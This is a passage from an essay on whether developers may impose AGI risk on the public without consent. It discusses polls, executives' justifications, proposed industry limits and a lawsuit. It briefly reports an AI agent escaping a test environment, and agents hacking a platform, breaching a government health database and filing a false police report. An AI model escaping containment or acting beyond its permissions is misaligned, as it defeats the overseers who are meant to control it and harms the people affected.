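Bostrom compares developing AGI to surgery, but a surgical patient decides whether to have the operation. AGI's developers would impose the risk on everyone at once, including people who had refused and children too young to decide. Haggstrom wants a solid majority of humanity to agree first, but admits that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a complete ban, which even he finds excessive.

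Supporters of AGI can reply that withholding it also imposes deaths on people without their consent. If AGI would cure ageing, people it could have saved would die every day it was delayed. A ban that suited the young and healthy could deprive old people of their only chance of a cure.

The reply shows that no policy has everyone's consent, but that does not make delaying AGI and launching it equal impositions. A delay denies people extra years they might have gained, while a failed launch takes away years they already expected to have. Doctors sometimes let dying patients try unproven drugs, partly because these patients mainly put themselves at risk, but launching AGI would also put people at risk who had not volunteered.

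A majority vote would not amount to consent in the surgeon's sense either. If 60% of the patients in a ward vote for everyone to have a risky operation, the other 40% have still not agreed to it. A vote is better understood as a fair way to settle a question when people cannot each choose for themselves. If so, a ban lasting decades needs public approval as much as a launch does.

Nobody has held a public vote on whether to make this bet, but there are polls. In an autumn 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI, 64% wanted no superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or wanted none ever, while 5% wanted it as soon as possible. That October the institute also published the Statement on Superintelligence, whose signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They call for a ban on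 developing superintelligence until there is both strong public support for it and broad scientific agreement that it can be safe and controllable.

The poll is weak evidence about the bet. It covered one rich country, and Bostrom's argument implies that people in poorer ones have more reason to hurry. The 64% also includes both people who want a delay and people who want a permanent ban, and it does not show what risk either group would accept for a much longer life.

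### How developers justify the risk

The leaders of AI companies mostly appeal to the size of the benefits and the difficulty of stopping everyone else. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued that the upside was so great that stopping AGI forever was neither possible nor desirable. In *Governance of superintelligence*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and his colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever called it risky even to try. They reasoned that superintelligence gets cheaper to build each year and that more and more groups are trying to build it, so stopping it would take something like a global surveillance regime, which might still fail.

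Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX has an AI division, gave a more personal reason at the launch of the Grok 4 model in July 2025. He said that AI would most likely be good for humanity, and that if it wasn't, he would at least like to be alive to see it happen. Satisfying his curiosity would not benefit the billions of other people who share the risk.

Amodei's reasons are partly personal too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He argues that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave authoritarian powers to build it, but that building it too fast is reckless. Anthropic's answer is a "race to the top", in which a company shows that careful development is profitable and rivals copy its methods to attract staff and customers. He concedes that this works best for the leading company, and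 that a company in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that developers can change the odds of disaster by how they train, test and restrict their systems. He therefore rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. He thinks the right choices can make the risk very small, and adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible.

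This is a fair objection to the simplest version of the bet, and models of waiting already include it. But some risk will remain after the safety work, and someone has to decide whether it is small enough. A company's promise to stop leaves that decision with the company, which profits from continuing.

The argument about rivals has some merit, since in the worked example a rival raises the break-even risk for society as well as for the executive. But it can justify a launch only if that launch is safer than the rival launch it prevents. Each company is also a rival in the other companies' arguments, so their fear of one another cannot show that racing is good for anyone else.

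### Limits that companies would share

By late 2026 the same executives were asking for limits. Amodei's September essay proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with nearly the access of employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and a slower pace, and that governments seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. He thinks an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk, because today's models, unlike those of 2023, are advanced enough for researchers to learn something useful from them. Anthropic adopted the proposal for outside evaluators on its own. In November Amodei outlined a law that would also require risk assessments and audits, and would limit how fast AI can improve itself.

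In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial racing is dangerous but questions whether the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race, preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential $30 trillion market.

On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future.

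They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is when it predicts text. Better models have lower perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures on a closely related measure and offered to work on shared ones, but gave three reasons why a limit should not rest on this measure alone. It misses what models learn in the later stage of training, when they practise tasks such as writing code and solving science problems. Companies could easily manipulate it. A limit on it would also encourage them to put more effort into that later stage.

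The technology journalist Ana Maria Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI has not proposed a first limit, an inspector or a penalty for breaking the rules. Altman and Brockman think society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but measuring capability does not determine what chance of catastrophe society should accept.

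Shared limits would still help with the race. OpenAI said it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a test environment, and that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. If every company had to stop in such cases, none would fall behind by being careful. But an agreement among developers would remove only the part of the problem caused by rivalry. In the worked example, it would lower the executive's limit from 69% to 50%, which is still above the public's limit of 20% without a rival.

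### Taking the decision to court

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). They cite the companies' own warnings that AI could someday destroy humanity, and argue that no other industry is allowed to treat its development of unsafe products as inevitable. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) had described the dangerous transition he expects AI to bring as inevitable.

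Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) also relies on harm that has already happened. It lists cases in which AI agents hacked an online platform, got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

Even a complete victory would not bind developers in China, so fear of rivals would remain. The case could also discourage executives from speaking openly about the dangers, since their warnings have become evidence against them. But an injunction suits extinction risk better than damages do, because a court can issue it before the launch. The threat of damages lowers k by making a company bear more of the losses from accidents that people survive, but nobody would be left to sue after an extinction.
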